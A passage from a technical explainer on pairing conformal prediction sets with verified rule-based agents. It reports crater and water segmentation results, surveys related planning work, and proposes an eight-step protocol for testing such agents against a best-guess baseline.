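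| Method | Moon craters: found | Moon craters: correct | Water: found | Water: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| COPPOL | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| COPPOL with repeated runs | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

The improvement on craters is large, but even the best version missed almost a third of the hazardous pixels. Bethell and colleagues don't give the α they used, so we can't tell from these figures whether the guarantee held.

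The better maps led to safer paths. In one lunar landscape, agents using the ordinary map spent about a third of their training time inside real craters. With the simpler version of COPPOL, that share fell to about a fifth, and with repeated runs it was often close to zero. After about 40,000 training steps, nearly all agents reached their goals, whichever map they used. Extra false alarms therefore did much less harm here than in the taxiing task, probably because a rover can usually drive around a marked area.

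COPPOL also performed well when the researchers added noise to the agent's distance measurements. This tested the path planner with poor inputs, not the conformal map with a new kind of image, so it provides little evidence about whether the coverage guarantee holds under changed conditions. The agent avoids hazards only because it loses points for entering them, and no verified rule forbids entering them.

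### The missing test with verified rules

No published system appears to pass conformal prediction sets to a verified belief-desire-intention program. The closest work doesn't use conformal prediction. Luckcuck and colleagues describe agents written in the language GWENDOLEN, whose code the model checker AJPF can verify. *Probabilistic Perception Revision in AgentSpeak(L)* combines a belief-desire-intention language with a probabilistic layer.

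Robotics researchers have connected conformal sets to planners. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) divides a map into cells and gives the planner a prediction set of labels for each cell. *CoSMO* (2026) extends this to objects outside a fixed list of categories, with rules about how far to stay from each kind of object. *Perceive With Confidence* went further in testing by using a real four-legged robot among chairs. These systems show that a planner can use conformal perception, but their planners don't have a belief store, guards or a proof about the program that chooses the actions.

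The conformal shield is the best available evidence for the design because it combines prediction sets with permissions from a model checker. It doesn't test the translation from sets to beliefs, so mistakes such as treating "not believed" as "false" or leaving old beliefs in the store would appear only in a test of a complete rule-based agent.

### A test protocol

The following protocol would test such an agent against one that acts on the network's single best guess. Both agents should use the same network, verified rules and fallback.

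1. **Choose the settings on separate runs.** Scarbro and Mangal selected each shield's best setting from the same runs they reported, which makes the results look slightly too good. They also tried six settings for each shield that tracked probabilities and only three for the conformal one. Freeze α, λ, the thresholds and the rules before the final test.

2. **Measure coverage in each state.** The table shows how many independent images engineers need for 95% confidence that the miss rate in a state is below a given limit. They should choose the row in advance. A state with a miss rate exactly at the limit would nearly always fail this test, so the sets need some margin.

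| Misses in the test | Images for a 5% limit | Images for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

3. **Record the sizes of the sets.** Report the share of empty, single-member and full sets in each state, as well as the average size. An average of two could mean that every set has two members, or that most have one and a few have 15. The agent would get stuck in very different places in these two cases.

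4. **Check every rule that fires.** Record the true state, the prediction set, the beliefs and the action. For each rule, report how often it fired while the set omitted the true state and how often it fired on a false belief. Also count the times a cautious rule should have fired but didn't. If a dangerous rule fires too rarely to judge, create more situations in which it should fire, and report those results separately.

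5. **Look for violations of the verified property.** False beliefs alone don't break a property about beliefs, so if the record shows that the property failed, the running program differs from the one that the engineers verified, or the proof is wrong.

6. **Run the complete agents on real image sequences.** Use the same starting points, lighting and random disturbances for both agents. A simulator must render a new image after each movement, because recorded video can't show what the camera would have seen after a different turn. Include shadows and dirt that persist for many frames. Add a third agent that tracks probabilities over time, to separate the benefit of prediction sets from the benefit of memory.

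7. **Report failure, stuck and success rates together.** An agent that never moves has no failures, so a low failure rate alone proves little. Follow each stuck run until the fallback succeeds or fails, and include those failures in the total. With 200 runs, a measured rate of 50% is accurate to about 7 percentage points either way. The numbers in the table above also apply to limits on the total failure rate, with independent runs in place of images and failures in place of misses.

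8. **Compare the results with the model checker's estimate.** If the aircraft fails much more often than the model predicts, check first whether the sets missed the true state more often than in calibration. If they didn't, look for misses that persist across frames, then for errors in the model of the aircraft's motion.
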